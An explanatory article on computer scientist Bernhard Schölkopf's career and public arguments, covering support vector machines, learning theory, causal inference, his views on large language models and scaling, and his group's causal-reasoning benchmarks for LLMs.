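# Bernhard Schölkopf's public views on causality, large language models and the future of AI

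## From kernel methods to the 2019 Körber Prize

Bernhard Schölkopf (born 1968) is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers infer rules from data instead of following rules people have written. He is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and scientific director of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. He is known for his work on kernel methods, a family of algorithms that includes the support vector machine, and for later work on cause and effect. In public he argues that learning from statistical patterns alone cannot give a machine causal understanding, and he campaigns for more AI research capacity in Europe.

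Much of the current interest in the first argument comes from large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving models by increasing data, model size and computing power. Neither LLMs nor scaling were prominent in public debate in 2019, when Schölkopf won the Körber European Science Prize and wrote a long essay on causality.

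### From physics to machine learning

Schölkopf grew up in a village south of Stuttgart and bought his first telescope at about twelve. He studied physics, mathematics and philosophy in Tübingen and London. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019), he explained why he left physics. He said that a student naively expects to learn what keeps the world together, but quantum mechanics brings back the observer, so how humans find structure becomes a research topic again. In 2019 he described his work similarly, as the study of how any intelligent system, human or machine, finds regularities in the world.

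A scholarship took Schölkopf to Bell Labs in the United States. Vladimir Vapnik, who later supervised his doctorate, was just beginning research into support vector machines there, according to Körber-Stiftung's press release for the prize, *The numerical devices of artificial intelligence* (2019). Schölkopf received his doctorate in computer science from the Technical University of Berlin in 1997. Within the next four years he worked at a German national research centre, Microsoft Research in Cambridge and a New York biotech start-up, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). He became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen in 2001 and a founding director of the Institute for Intelligent Systems in 2011. He also worked part-time for Amazon from 2017 to 2023.

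### Learning from examples

Statistical learning means inferring a rule from example data that predicts well on new data of the same kind. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), a primer for non-specialists, starts from pairs (X, Y), where X is an input such as an image and Y is its label, for instance "car" or "not a car". An unknown probability distribution P generates the pairs. An algorithm receives n of them and returns a function f that assigns a label to any input, including inputs not among the examples.

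Two quantities measure how good f is. The empirical risk is its average error on the n examples, which can be calculated from the data. The risk, R(f), is its expected error on data drawn from P, which can't be calculated without knowing P. A rule generalises well when the two are close, but they can be far apart. If a physicist measures the force needed to drag objects of different weights over a rough surface, the points may fall almost on a straight line. A sufficiently wiggly curve passes through every point and has zero empirical risk, but if the straight line is the true law, the curve will predict new measurements worse than the line. Learning theory therefore studies how rich a set of functions an algorithm may choose from, given the number of examples it has.

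Some error may also be unavoidable. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best possible guess of a person's sex from that height is wrong 40% of the time. A learning algorithm can at best approach this minimum error rate.

The guarantees assume that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that every example, in training and in use, is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution, P. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf make no assumption about the shape of P, but they call independence "a rather strong assumption". Handwritten digits collected from many writers satisfy it well enough, but data from drug discovery do not. Testing a compound is expensive, so chemists choose by hand which compounds to test, and the labelled examples do not represent the rest. Schölkopf's later criticism of machine learning starts from the two conditions of independence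 and a fixed distribution, which he had been teaching to beginners for years.

### The support vector machine

A support vector machine sorts inputs into two classes by drawing a boundary between them. With two measurements per input, each example is a point in a plane and the boundary is a straight line. With more measurements, the boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a line in higher dimensions. If one such boundary separates the classes, infinitely many do, and the support vector machine picks the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip between the boundary and the nearest examples on either side.

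The boundary is the set of points x with ⟨w, x⟩ + b = 0, where w is a vector perpendicular to the boundary, b is a number that shifts it and ⟨w, x⟩ is the dot product. If the labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and w and b are scaled so that ⟨w, x⟩ + b is exactly +1 or −1 for the nearest examples, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide. The widest strip therefore comes from making ‖w‖ as small as possible while every example satisfies y(⟨w, x⟩ + b) ≥ 1. The boundary depends only on the examples at the edge of the strip, called support vectors, so deleting all the others would not move it. For classes that overlap, a modified version allows some examples to violate the condition but penalizes the violations.

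A wide margin makes the rule less sensitive to small differences between a new input and the old ones. It also limits how closely the boundary can fit chance patterns in the examples, the danger illustrated by the wiggly curve.

In many problems, no straight boundary separates the classes, for example when one class fills a disc and the other surrounds it. Kernel methods map the inputs into a space with more dimensions, called the feature space, and draw a flat boundary there. For the disc, one can map a point (x₁, x₂) to the three numbers x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². The equation of the circle, x₁² + x₂² = r², then describes a flat plane in the new space, which separates the two classes.

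The computer does not have to carry out the map, which may have an enormous number of dimensions. The algorithm uses the data only through dot products, and a function called a kernel calculates the dot product in feature space directly from the original inputs. In the example, the kernel is the square of the ordinary dot product. For the points (1, 2) and (3, 1), the ordinary dot product is 5 and its square is 25. Computing the three new coordinates of each point and then taking the dot product also gives 25. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, point out that some kernels take little computation to evaluate even when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Researchers call this substitution the kernel trick. It gave them nonlinear methods with the well-understood mathematics of linear ones, and in the 1990s the first such systems read handwritten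 digits almost as well as people did.

### Correlation and intervention

Everything so far concerns prediction in a system where nobody intervenes. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) uses the reported correlation between storks and human birth rates across European countries to show what changes when somebody does. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a confounder, meaning a common cause such as economic development, might drive both. All three explanations can produce the same joint distribution of storks and births, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them without further assumptions.

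In an invented example, half of all districts are rural and half urban. Storks nest in 80% of the rural districts and 20% of the urban ones, and birth rates are high in 70% of rural and 30% of urban districts, whether or not storks nest there. Then 62% of the districts with storks have high birth rates, against 38% of those without, so storks are useful for predicting births. If a government then settled storks in every district, the share with high birth rates would stay at 50%, because storks have no effect on births. This is an intervention, the setting of a variable from outside, written do(storks = present). A model that learned the 62% figure made no statistical error, but the figure describes districts where storks were observed and doesn't predict what happens when a government puts them there.

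By 2019 Schölkopf and his colleagues had spent about a decade on the two-variable version of this problem, looking for extra assumptions under which observations alone can reveal which variable is the cause.

### What the Körber Prize honoured

Körber-Stiftung, a foundation in Hamburg, announced the award on 26 June 2019 and presented it in Hamburg City Hall on 13 September. The foundation had raised the prize money to one million euros that year.

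The 2019 Körber Prize honoured Schölkopf's earlier work. Körber-Stiftung credited him with "mathematical methods" that had contributed to AI's recent successes, and named support vector machines as the source of his worldwide renown. Its press release mentions causality later, as a promising new field that his team "is currently investigating". The Max Planck Society's *Körber Prize 2019 for Bernhard Schölkopf* (2019) likewise gives machine learning as the reason for the prize and describes causal inference as his current work. It would be wrong to cite the award as an endorsement of his causal research, though he planned to spend the money on causal inference and on workshops for ELLIS, the network of European AI researchers that he co-founded.

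In both announcements, Schölkopf illustrated the newer work with the example of an altered traffic sign. If someone pastes over a 30 km/h sign in a built-up area so that it looks like a 120 km/h sign, a driverless car ought to infer from the context that it should ignore it.

Some of the publicity was imprecise. The Max Planck Society credited Schölkopf with a decisive part in the success of photo sorting and machine translation on smartphones, but by 2019 those features relied mostly on deep neural networks, not support vector machines. DW's *German AI professor wins top science prize* (2019) wrongly described support vector machines, which solve a geometry problem, as attempts to mimic the human brain. From 2014 to 2019, however, Schölkopf did chair the advisory committee of the Canadian research programme, founded by Geoffrey Hinton, that helped to establish deep learning.

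Schölkopf later shared the BBVA Foundation's Frontiers of Knowledge Award with Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik, and the 2022 Allen Newell Award with Stuart Russell. Germany awarded him its Order of Merit in 2025. For 2026, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists a seat on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, election to the Royal Society and an honorary doctorate from Aalto University in Finland. In November 2026 he was elected to the German order Pour le mérite, which has about 80 members from the sciences and arts. Knauth (2026) reported the election in *Promi-News* on 12 November, after the culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, announced it, and the regional paper SWP followed on 18 November with *Tübinger Informatiker ausgezeichnet*. He is to receive the insignia in Berlin on 30 May 2027.

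### Energy, information and "hype"

When Schölkopf received the Körber Prize, DW quoted him as saying, "We are in the middle of the third industrial revolution." He had already put forward this idea in March 2018 in a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* opinion piece titled *Die kybernetische Revolution* ("The Cybernetic Revolution"). He developed the idea in the causality essay.

Steam and water power drove the first industrial revolution, and electrification drove the second about a century later. Schölkopf sees both as revolutions in generating and converting energy. The present transformation, which began in the mid-twentieth century under the name of cybernetics, is about information instead. People can process information themselves, but processing it on an industrial scale requires computers, and processing it intelligently requires AI. He divides this revolution into two phases as well. The first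 brought electronic computers, programming languages and attempts to build AI by manipulating symbols. The second, still under way, relies on machines learning rules from data instead of people devising them. Coal, electricity and computing each created industries, and machine learning has added data collection and "clickwork", in which people label examples for pay. He expected new markets to follow for causal information, meaning data on the effects of interventions.

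Schölkopf points to several gaps in the analogy. A buyer can use energy only once, but can copy a dataset at almost no cost. The concept of information is also unfinished, much as the concept of energy was until the mathematician Emmy Noether traced energy's conservation to the fact that the laws of physics are the same at all times. Schölkopf speculates that information might be conserved for a similar reason, though his practical claims do not depend on this.

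The largest of those claims is that the change is "potentially even more significant" than the first two industrial revolutions. Schölkopf supports it in one sentence, saying that the ability to process information is arguably the basis of human dominance on the planet. That is a good reason to expect wide effects but a weak basis for ranking them against those of electricity, and he offers no measure for the comparison. He mentions privacy, the conditions of clickworkers and China's use of machine learning to steer citizens' behaviour, but he does not predict where the change will lead, saying that such forecasts are science fiction at best.

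A month after the ceremony, Times Higher Education asked him which AI headlines were hype. He acknowledged major progress on hard problems such as object recognition and translation. But he said that in all of these problems the data represent the task and the future looks like the past, and that machines remain poor at applying knowledge from one problem to a related one. He warned against naive extrapolation and added, "Everything that's related to super-intelligence, I would say at this point, is hype." Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual ability.

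Schölkopf's claim of a revolution greater than electrification is compatible with his dismissal of superintelligence in the same year, because a technology can transform society without being generally intelligent. The steam engine did so with no intelligence at all. Software that recognises objects, translates and predicts what customers will buy can likewise remake whole industries while remaining useless for any task outside its training.

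Schölkopf uses learning theory to explain both the successes and the limits of machine learning. He attributes the recent successes to massive data, flexible models, fast computers and, "often ignored", problems that were i.i.d. or that engineers had made so. For such problems, theorems guarantee that suitable algorithms approach the lowest achievable risk as examples accumulate, so he was not surprised that machines could match or beat people. The theorems do not cover cases such as a cow on a beach, which a vision system may fail to recognise if its training pictures showed cows in other places. He notes that "generalisation" can mean moving from one data point to the next or from one problem to the next, and that the second is much harder, though animals are good at it. He thought causal models could help machines improve.

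The two views are still in tension. People who take superintelligence seriously often share Schölkopf's premise that humans dominate because of how they process information, and conclude that machines with more of that ability could end human dominance. In the interview he objected that machines were weak at transfer, which was a limit of the technology at the time and not a barrier in principle. His "at this point" allows for that. Seven months after the interview, OpenAI published GPT-3, an LLM that could take on many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

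## The argument that statistical learning is not enough, 2019 to 2022

Schölkopf argued that machines are weak at transfer because they learn correlations, which do not determine what happens when conditions change or somebody intervenes. He set this out in the 2019 essay, published in 2022 in a book on the work of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the formal language of causality. He restated it with more mathematics in *From statistical to causal learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022), written with Julius von Kügelgen, of the same institute, for the International Congress of Mathematicians (ICM). The congress scheduled the accompanying lecture in Section 17, on statistics and data analysis (ICM, 2022). Schölkopf gave a plenary lecture on the subject, *Statistical to Causal AI* (Schölkopf, 2021), at the signal-processing conference ICASSP.

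### Where the guarantees stop

Learning theory limits how far a rule's error on new data can exceed its error on the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule f in a given set satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √( [h(log(2n/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)] / n )

Here n is the number of examples, R(f) is the risk and R_emp(f) is the empirical risk. The VC dimension, h, is the largest number of points that rules in the set can divide into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three suitably placed points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. With h = 3 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.45 for 100 examples and 0.06 for 10,000. Fitting people's names to their telephone numbers requires a model with a very large h, which makes the bound useless.

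Both risks refer to the same distribution, P. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" if the data no longer come from P. A vision system that fails to recognize the cow on the beach can still have a tiny risk, because P contains hardly any such pictures. The 2019 essay adds the case of an attacker who makes a classifier confuse traffic signs by adding noise too faint for people to see. More examples from P would shrink the square-root term but would not necessarily fix either failure.

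People can also change the distribution by acting on a prediction. In an example from the essay, a web shop recommends a laptop to a shopper looking for a laptop rucksack, who presumably owns a laptop already. The two purchases are correlated, and each gives the same amount of information about the other. But a recommendation is an intervention, and owning a laptop leads people to buy the rucksack, not the other way round.

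### One correlation, several explanations

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen connect correlation to causation through the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle. Under this principle, if X and Y are statistically dependent, some variable Z influences both and explains the whole dependence, so that X and Y are independent among cases with the same value of Z. Z may be X or Y itself, which covers the cases where one causes the other. The principle thus allows all three explanations of the correlation between storks and births, which observation alone cannot tell apart.

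The ICM paper illustrates the consequences with two invented genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with the same trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Both genes predict the trait equally well, but switching off gene A reduces the trait, while switching off gene B has no effect. A biologist with only the measurements could not tell which gene to target.

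### Structural causal models

Schölkopf represents the missing information with a structural causal model, a set of assignments that compute each variable from its direct causes and a noise term:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, fᵢ is a fixed function, and the noise Uᵢ covers everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program, so one cannot rearrange the line to compute the cause from the effect. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen usually assume that the graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden confounders.

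To model the intervention do(Xᵢ = x), one replaces the line for Xᵢ with Xᵢ := x and leaves the other lines unchanged. The arrows into Xᵢ disappear because its usual causes no longer affect it.

In an invented example, Z = 1 for patients with the mild form of an illness, X = 1 for those who take a drug and Y = 1 for those who recover. Half of all patients have the mild form, but they make up 80% of those who take the drug. Among people who take it, 90% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe cases recover. Z is a confounder, since it affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Observing and intervening then give different answers:

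P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

Of the people who took the drug, 78% recovered. If doctors gave it to everyone, 60% would recover. The recovery rate in each group stays the same and only the mix of patients changes.

Both calculations use only observational data, but the second also requires the assumption that Z comes before X. Suppose instead that Z recorded an effect of the drug, such as a lower fever, and that there were no confounders. If everyone were given the drug, 80% would then have the lower fever and 78% would recover. Both explanations fit the data exactly but imply different recovery rates under the intervention, so no amount of such data can show whether 60% or 78% would recover.

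In early 2020 the share of confirmed Covid-19 cases that ended in death was lower in Italy than in China in every age group, but higher overall, because Italy's patients were older. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen place age on the causal path from country to death, so they would compare the overall rates to estimate the total effect of country. A well-known comparison of kidney-stone treatments shows the same reversal, but stone size is a confounder there, so analysts have to compare patients whose stones are of similar size.

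### Counterfactuals

A structural causal model can also answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a given case had something been different. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen take the model Y := 3X + U, where U is noise, observe X = 2 and Y = 6.5, and ask what Y would have been had X been 1. The noise must have been 6.5 − 3 × 2 = 0.5. Keeping that noise and setting X to 1 gives 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. For a new case the noise is unknown, so setting X to 1, written do(X = 1), gives only a distribution for Y, centred on 3.

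Some statisticians distrust this step because nobody can observe what would have happened. The ICM paper cites Philip Dawid, who argued in 2000 for causal inference without counterfactuals. A variant of the example shows why one might agree with him. In this variant, the model adds the noise when X is at least 1.5 and subtracts it when X is lower. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this model and the original predict the same results for all observations and experiments. But the variant's counterfactual answer is 3 × 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, while the original's is 3.5, and no data on X and Y could show which is right.

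Schölkopf and von Kügelgen accept that counterfactuals are unfalsifiable, and point out that people seem to reason with them from early childhood. But reasoning that comes naturally can still give wrong answers. A better reply would be that their case against purely statistical learning needs only claims about interventions, which experiments can test.

### Learning causes from data

With three or more variables, observations can at least rule out some graphs. If X affects Z only through Y, then X and Z become independent once Y is known. If X and Z are separate causes of Y, they are independent at first and become dependent once Y is known. Algorithms test for such patterns, but several graphs often share the same pattern, and just ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops.

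With only two variables, there are no such patterns to test, so the Tübingen group turned to assumptions about the functions. Suppose Y := f(X) + V, where the noise V is independent of X. Then no model of the same form fits in the reverse direction, except in special cases such as a straight line with normally distributed noise. Take Y := X² + V, with X spread evenly around zero. When Y is near 4, X is near 2 or −2, but when Y is near 0, X is near 0. The scatter in predicting X from Y therefore depends on Y, so it can't be independent noise. Several methods now detect the causal direction better than chance on benchmark data, a modest success on a problem that researchers had considered unsolvable.

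Critics pointed out that inferring causes from observations requires assumptions. Schölkopf replied in the essay that ordinary machine learning from finite data requires them too. He is right, but causal assumptions are harder to check. New data from the same source can reveal a bad predictive rule, whereas a wrong causal graph may fit that data perfectly and fail only when somebody intervenes.

### Independent causal mechanisms

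Schölkopf also assumes the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the processes generating data are separate modules that neither influence nor carry information about one another. He explains it with the altitude A and average temperature T of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Their joint distribution equals both p(A)p(T|A) and p(T)p(A|T). The countries have stations at different heights, so p(A) differs between them. But p(T|A) reflects the physics that makes high places colder, and should be much the same in both.

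Suppose that 20% of the stations in one country and 50% in another are at high altitude, and that in both countries 90% of high stations and 10% of low ones are cold. The same rule for predicting cold from altitude works in both countries, but a rule for predicting altitude from cold has to change, because 69% of cold stations are high in the first country and 90% in the second.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually alter only a few mechanisms. If so, a system whose modules match the mechanisms would have little to relearn when conditions changed.

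The principle also led to a testable prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives unlabelled inputs as well as labelled examples. If the inputs cause the labels, the distribution of inputs should contain no information about how the labels depend on them, so the extra data should not help. The extra data can help when the labels cause the inputs, as when a program infers a disease from its symptoms. Schölkopf presented the prediction in a lecture at a leading machine learning conference, and his group then found that published benchmark results agreed with it. A review of existing results is weaker evidence than a new experiment, but it tested the principle on data that other people had collected.

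### Causal representation learning

Everything so far assumes that somebody has already chosen the variables, but an image consists of pixels, with no variables for "cow" or "beach". Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn causally related high-level variables from raw data such as images. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write the raw data as X = g(S), where S contains a small number of hidden causal variables and g turns them into, for instance, an image. The task is to recover the hidden variables, their causal graph and their mechanisms from X.

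They conclude that there is "no hope" of doing this in general from i.i.d. data alone. They base this on a 1999 result by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen about the easier problem in which the hidden variables are all independent. For example, if two independent hidden variables are normally distributed with the same variance and plotted as coordinates, rotating the axes by any angle gives new coordinates that are also independent and normally distributed. A function that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same images from the new coordinates, so no number of images can reveal which pair is the original. The problem is harder still when the hidden variables also influence one another.

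Researchers therefore look for more information, such as data from several environments or several views of the same scene. Cropping or blurring a photograph, for example, creates a new view with a different style but the same content. Von Kügelgen, Schölkopf and colleagues proved that, under certain technical assumptions, common training methods that compare such views can isolate the content as a whole, though not the separate variables within it.

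The 2019 essay also describes an experiment on learning mechanisms instead of variables. Neural-network modules competed to undo unknown distortions of handwritten characters, such as shifts and inverted contrast, and only the module that did best on a character was trained further on it. Each module came to specialise in one distortion, and the modules could then undo the distortions in Sanskrit characters too. Because the researchers had built the distortions as separate operations, the experiment does not show whether such modules would emerge from training on ordinary photographs.

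### The telescope as a confounder

In 2019, 2021 and 2022 Schölkopf used the same example from astronomy. NASA's Kepler space telescope observed 150,000 stars over four years, looking for the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. The dimming was often orders of magnitude smaller than the telescope's errors. Schölkopf and his collaborators at New York University noticed that measurements of stars light years apart shared noise. The stars could not be affecting one another, so the telescope had to be the confounder.

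The team predicted each star's brightness from many other stars and subtracted the prediction. This removed the variation the stars shared and kept what was specific to each star, including any sign of a planet. The method recovers the star's own signal, up to a constant, if the telescope's error adds to that signal and can be fully predicted from the other stars.

In 2013 a technical failure left Kepler unable to point precisely, and the resulting larger errors made the method more useful. Combined with a model of planetary transits, the method led to 36 planet candidates, and astronomers later validated 21 of them as planets, 17 for the first time. The regression was ordinary statistics, and people supplied the causal knowledge that the prediction was the part to discard. The case is therefore good evidence that causal reasoning is useful in data analysis, but not evidence that a machine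 can discover causes for itself.

One of the planets, K2-18b, became famous in 2019, when astronomers reported water vapour in its atmosphere from Hubble telescope observations. Schölkopf called this a "breakthrough in astronomy" that his method had enabled, and the ICM paper repeated the report in 2022. By then other researchers had argued that methane was the likelier source of the signal, and observations with the James Webb telescope later supported them. *Carbon-bearing Molecules in a Possible Hycean Atmosphere* (2023), by Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues, reported a detection of methane but not of water vapour. *A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b* (2025), by Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues, reported no detectable water vapour in four further transits. Björn Benneke, the lead author of one of the 2019 reports, co-wrote the 2025 paper.

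Hu and colleagues infer that K2-18b has a water-rich interior, possibly with an ocean, and suggest that water vapour condenses before it reaches the upper atmosphere. In *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18b and Implications for its Formation*, Fernández-Rodríguez, Morello and colleagues (2025) instead favour a hydrogen-rich atmosphere around a planet that formed with little water. *Characterising M dwarf host stars of two candidate Hycean worlds* (2025) still credits the planet's discovery to the 2015 search that used Schölkopf's method.

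### How far the argument reaches

The two stories about the drug prove the central claim that, without further assumptions, passive observations from one unchanging distribution cannot determine the effect of an intervention. But this limit applies to what such data contain, and does not imply that a trained neural network cannot acquire causal knowledge.

If the drug data came from a randomised trial, mild cases would make up half of the people who took the drug. The same purely statistical learner would then correctly estimate that 60% of people recover when given the drug, with only the data changed. Schölkopf grants something similar in the essay, noting that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, sometimes estimates the effects of interventions directly. A network's design also builds in assumptions by favouring some functions over others, and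 large training sets mix data from many sources, including reports of experiments. It would take experiments to find out whether all this is enough to give LLMs, or any other system, causal knowledge.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen concede that both genes remain useful for prediction as long as nobody intervenes, and the 2019 essay calls statistical learning "fine" for i.i.d. prediction. They also acknowledge that they have no general equivalent, for changed conditions, of the learning-theory bound, and they describe most work on that problem as empirical. When they compare types of model, they mark only statistical models as definitely learnable from data and put a question mark beside causal ones. They also suspect that high-level variables with a well-defined causal model may be "the exception rather than the rule".

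Schölkopf also became more cautious in how he summarized the case. In 2019 he tied causality to "the hard open problems of machine learning and AI" as a whole. In the abstract of his 2021 plenary, he wrote that causality could help with "some of" those problems. The ICM paper repeats this qualification and adds that progress "may require" a better understanding of how to infer causes from data.

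## Large language models and scaling, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the congress for which Schölkopf and von Kügelgen wrote their paper. LLMs learn by predicting text, so they looked like a direct test of the claim that statistical learning is not enough. Schölkopf's main published statements about them are an interview, a podcast conversation and two essays written with a colleague.

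### A machine that writes fiction

In their July 2023 essay *Borges and AI*, Schölkopf and Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher then at Meta, looked for a better picture of LLMs than the rebellious machines of science fiction. They took it from the stories of the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, which describe a library of all possible books and a novel in which every possible outcome occurs.

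Bottou and Schölkopf imagine an infinite collection of every text that a person could read and at least superficially understand, whether or not anyone has written it. A device reads the words on a paper tape, picks a random place in the collection where the same words occur, prints the word that follows, and repeats the process. They call this device a perfect language model, which real LLMs approximate. A network can approximate an infinite collection because texts are related by transformations, such as changes of tense, name or tone. During training, the network learns basic forms and the transformations between them, slowly at first and then faster, as the similarities already found help reveal others.

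The device follows "only narrative necessity". Everything it prints is a plausible invention, whether or not it has the facts. If a user wonders whether it is sentient, its answers draw on the science fiction in its training data. It responds like a weak student when a user addresses it like a professor correcting one.

This describes a model trained only to continue text. The essay leaves open whether further training could turn a fiction machine into one that checks facts, and suggests building separate "verification machines". AI companies have since trained models with rewards for correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, so truth affects what the network learns on those problems. The essay's description is out of date there, but its suggestion of adding verifiers has held up well.

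In April 2025, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) argued in *The Fiction Machine* that invention is part of intelligence. To understand a historical battle, they write, people imagine what would have happened if the general had chosen differently or the weather had been better, and they fill in the answer from other battles they have read about, including fictional ones. "We ourselves are fiction machines", they conclude. This view puts LLMs closer to causal understanding than anything in the 2019 essay, but a story about the battle in better weather only has to be plausible, while a counterfactual in a structural causal model has to keep everything else about that particular battle as it was.

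### What he said in his own name

Late in 2023, Schölkopf gave an interview before his Christmas Lecture at Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences. In the interview, Leopoldina's *Don’t chase after the Americans*, he says that finding cause and effect is "impossible with data alone". He adds that it becomes possible if one can intervene, and sometimes if conditions change by themselves. He was answering a question about finding causes in data, and LLMs had not yet come up, so the quote is not a verdict on ChatGPT.

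When the interviewer asked about ChatGPT, Schölkopf said it was "absolutely fascinating" how well such systems work. He described them as "a kind of distillation" of the cultural achievements that humanity has written down. Because chatting with them feels like chatting with a person, he said, people are tempted to credit them with properties they lack. He warned that people might think the problem of intelligence had been solved and that they understood how it worked.

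In spring 2024, at a conference on causality in Los Angeles, Schölkopf told the Causal Bandits Podcast (*From Physics to Causal AI & Back*) that most of the impressive things AI can do are "still large scale pattern recognition". But he said that AI researchers had been "a little bit too fast" to dismiss correlational learning, that current systems show how far it can go, and that much of what people do may rest on it.

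In the podcast, Schölkopf bases his case for causality on limited resources. An animal can't train on the whole internet or grow its brain without limit, so it has to reuse what it learns. For example, sunlight changes colour between morning and noon, so a ripe apple reflects a different spectrum at each time, yet it looks the same to us. The visual system learns one correction for the light and applies it to pears and faces as well. AI developers are under no such pressure, he says, because "we just make the system bigger and bigger".

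That complaint about efficiency is the nearest he comes to a view of scaling, and he does not predict that scaling will stop working. It is a weaker objection than the earlier one, that correlations can mislead when conditions change, because a company with enough data and computers may not care that an animal would have learned the same thing with less of both.

What he finds missing is what the ethologist Konrad Lorenz called acting in an imagined space. Schölkopf takes a criterion for it from the physicist Heinrich Hertz. Moving an object and then looking at it should give the same result as looking first and then imagining the move. If r turns a state s of the world into a mental representation, a is an action and a* is the imagined version of that action, the requirement is

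r(a(s)) = a*(r(s))

A system that meets it can try out actions in an internal simulator, which AI researchers call a world model, without risking its life each time. Schölkopf still backed the idea in May 2026, when ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) announced KE:SAI, a Franco-German laboratory for AI in the physical world, and he predicted "scalable, open-source breakthroughs in world modeling". He evidently has no objection to scale itself. His CV also notes that his former student Giambattista Parascandolo leads OpenAI's team on reasoning. Parascandolo was lead author on the paper in which competing modules learned to undo distortions of handwritten characters.

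### Risk and society

*Borges and AI*, written with Bottou, is still Schölkopf's fullest statement on risk. The essay only briefly discusses the fear of an all-knowing machine that outlives humanity. The "darker temptation" it describes is that people will hand over their thinking to a machine that is indifferent to truth and that others can manipulate. Bottou and Schölkopf are also uneasy about the remedy, which is that companies might monitor models in use and steer them towards safer stories. They worry that if almost everyone thinks with the help of LLMs, power over what the models write becomes power over what people think.

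Most of these dangers depend on a reader believing the text. An LLM that works as an agent, running programs and sending messages, can do damage without persuading anybody. The essay mentions this only briefly, in its example of a military system that fires missiles at imaginary threats.

Schölkopf has said little in public about how likely a catastrophe is. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*, but that role does not commit him to its findings. The Hector Fellow Academy, in *Video portrait Hector Fellow Bernhard Schölkopf* (2025), describes him as advocating a responsible approach to AI and being concerned about its influence on politics and public opinion.

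### Two tests from his group

Schölkopf also co-wrote two tests of whether LLMs can reason about causes. Zhijing Jin, then a doctoral student in his group, led both.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems generated from causal graphs. In each problem, a model is given the correlations and independencies among two to six variables and must judge whether a causal claim follows. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the stated correlations. For example, if A and B both correlate with C but are independent of each other, and there are no hidden variables, then C must be their common effect, so the claim that A causes C is valid. The same claim is invalid if all three correlate but A and C become independent once B is known, because A may affect C through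 B, C may affect A through B, or B may cause both. The variables are identified only by letters, so the model has no facts about them to recall.

They tested 17 models. Because most of the claims were invalid, they used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of valid claims a model identifies with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct. Random guessing scored about 20, GPT-4 about 29 and the best model, a small one called BART, about 33. Training on the problems raised the best score to about 95, but the score fell sharply when the team renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

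Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions that include numbers. A question based on the drug example would give the shares of mild and severe cases and the recovery rates, and ask whether giving everyone the drug would make recovery more likely. Other questions concern plain correlations or counterfactuals. A program works out each correct answer from a causal graph. Some stories contradict common sense or use made-up words, again to prevent models from recalling answers. GPT-4 got 62% right, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 70% when the prompt led it through drawing the graph, classifying the question, writing the formula and inserting the numbers.

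These scores are out of date. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, soon did much better on Corr2Cause. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested such models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and found large gains over conventional LLMs. When they also split each problem into stages, the scores were nearly three times those of conventional baselines. As of December 2026, those reasoning models are old too.

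Every question in both tests contains all the information needed to answer it, and an ordinary computer program can solve them all. The tests therefore measure deduction, which is not quite what Schölkopf's argument is about. The 2023 models' failures don't show that their training data lacked causal information, and a perfect score today would not show that a model can discover causes in the world.

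### Names instead of numbers

Some of the best early evidence on the other side came from data that Schölkopf's own group had collected. The Tübingen cause-effect dataset contains about a hundred pairs of measured variables with a known causal direction, such as altitude and temperature. Kıçıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 chose the right direction for 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method.

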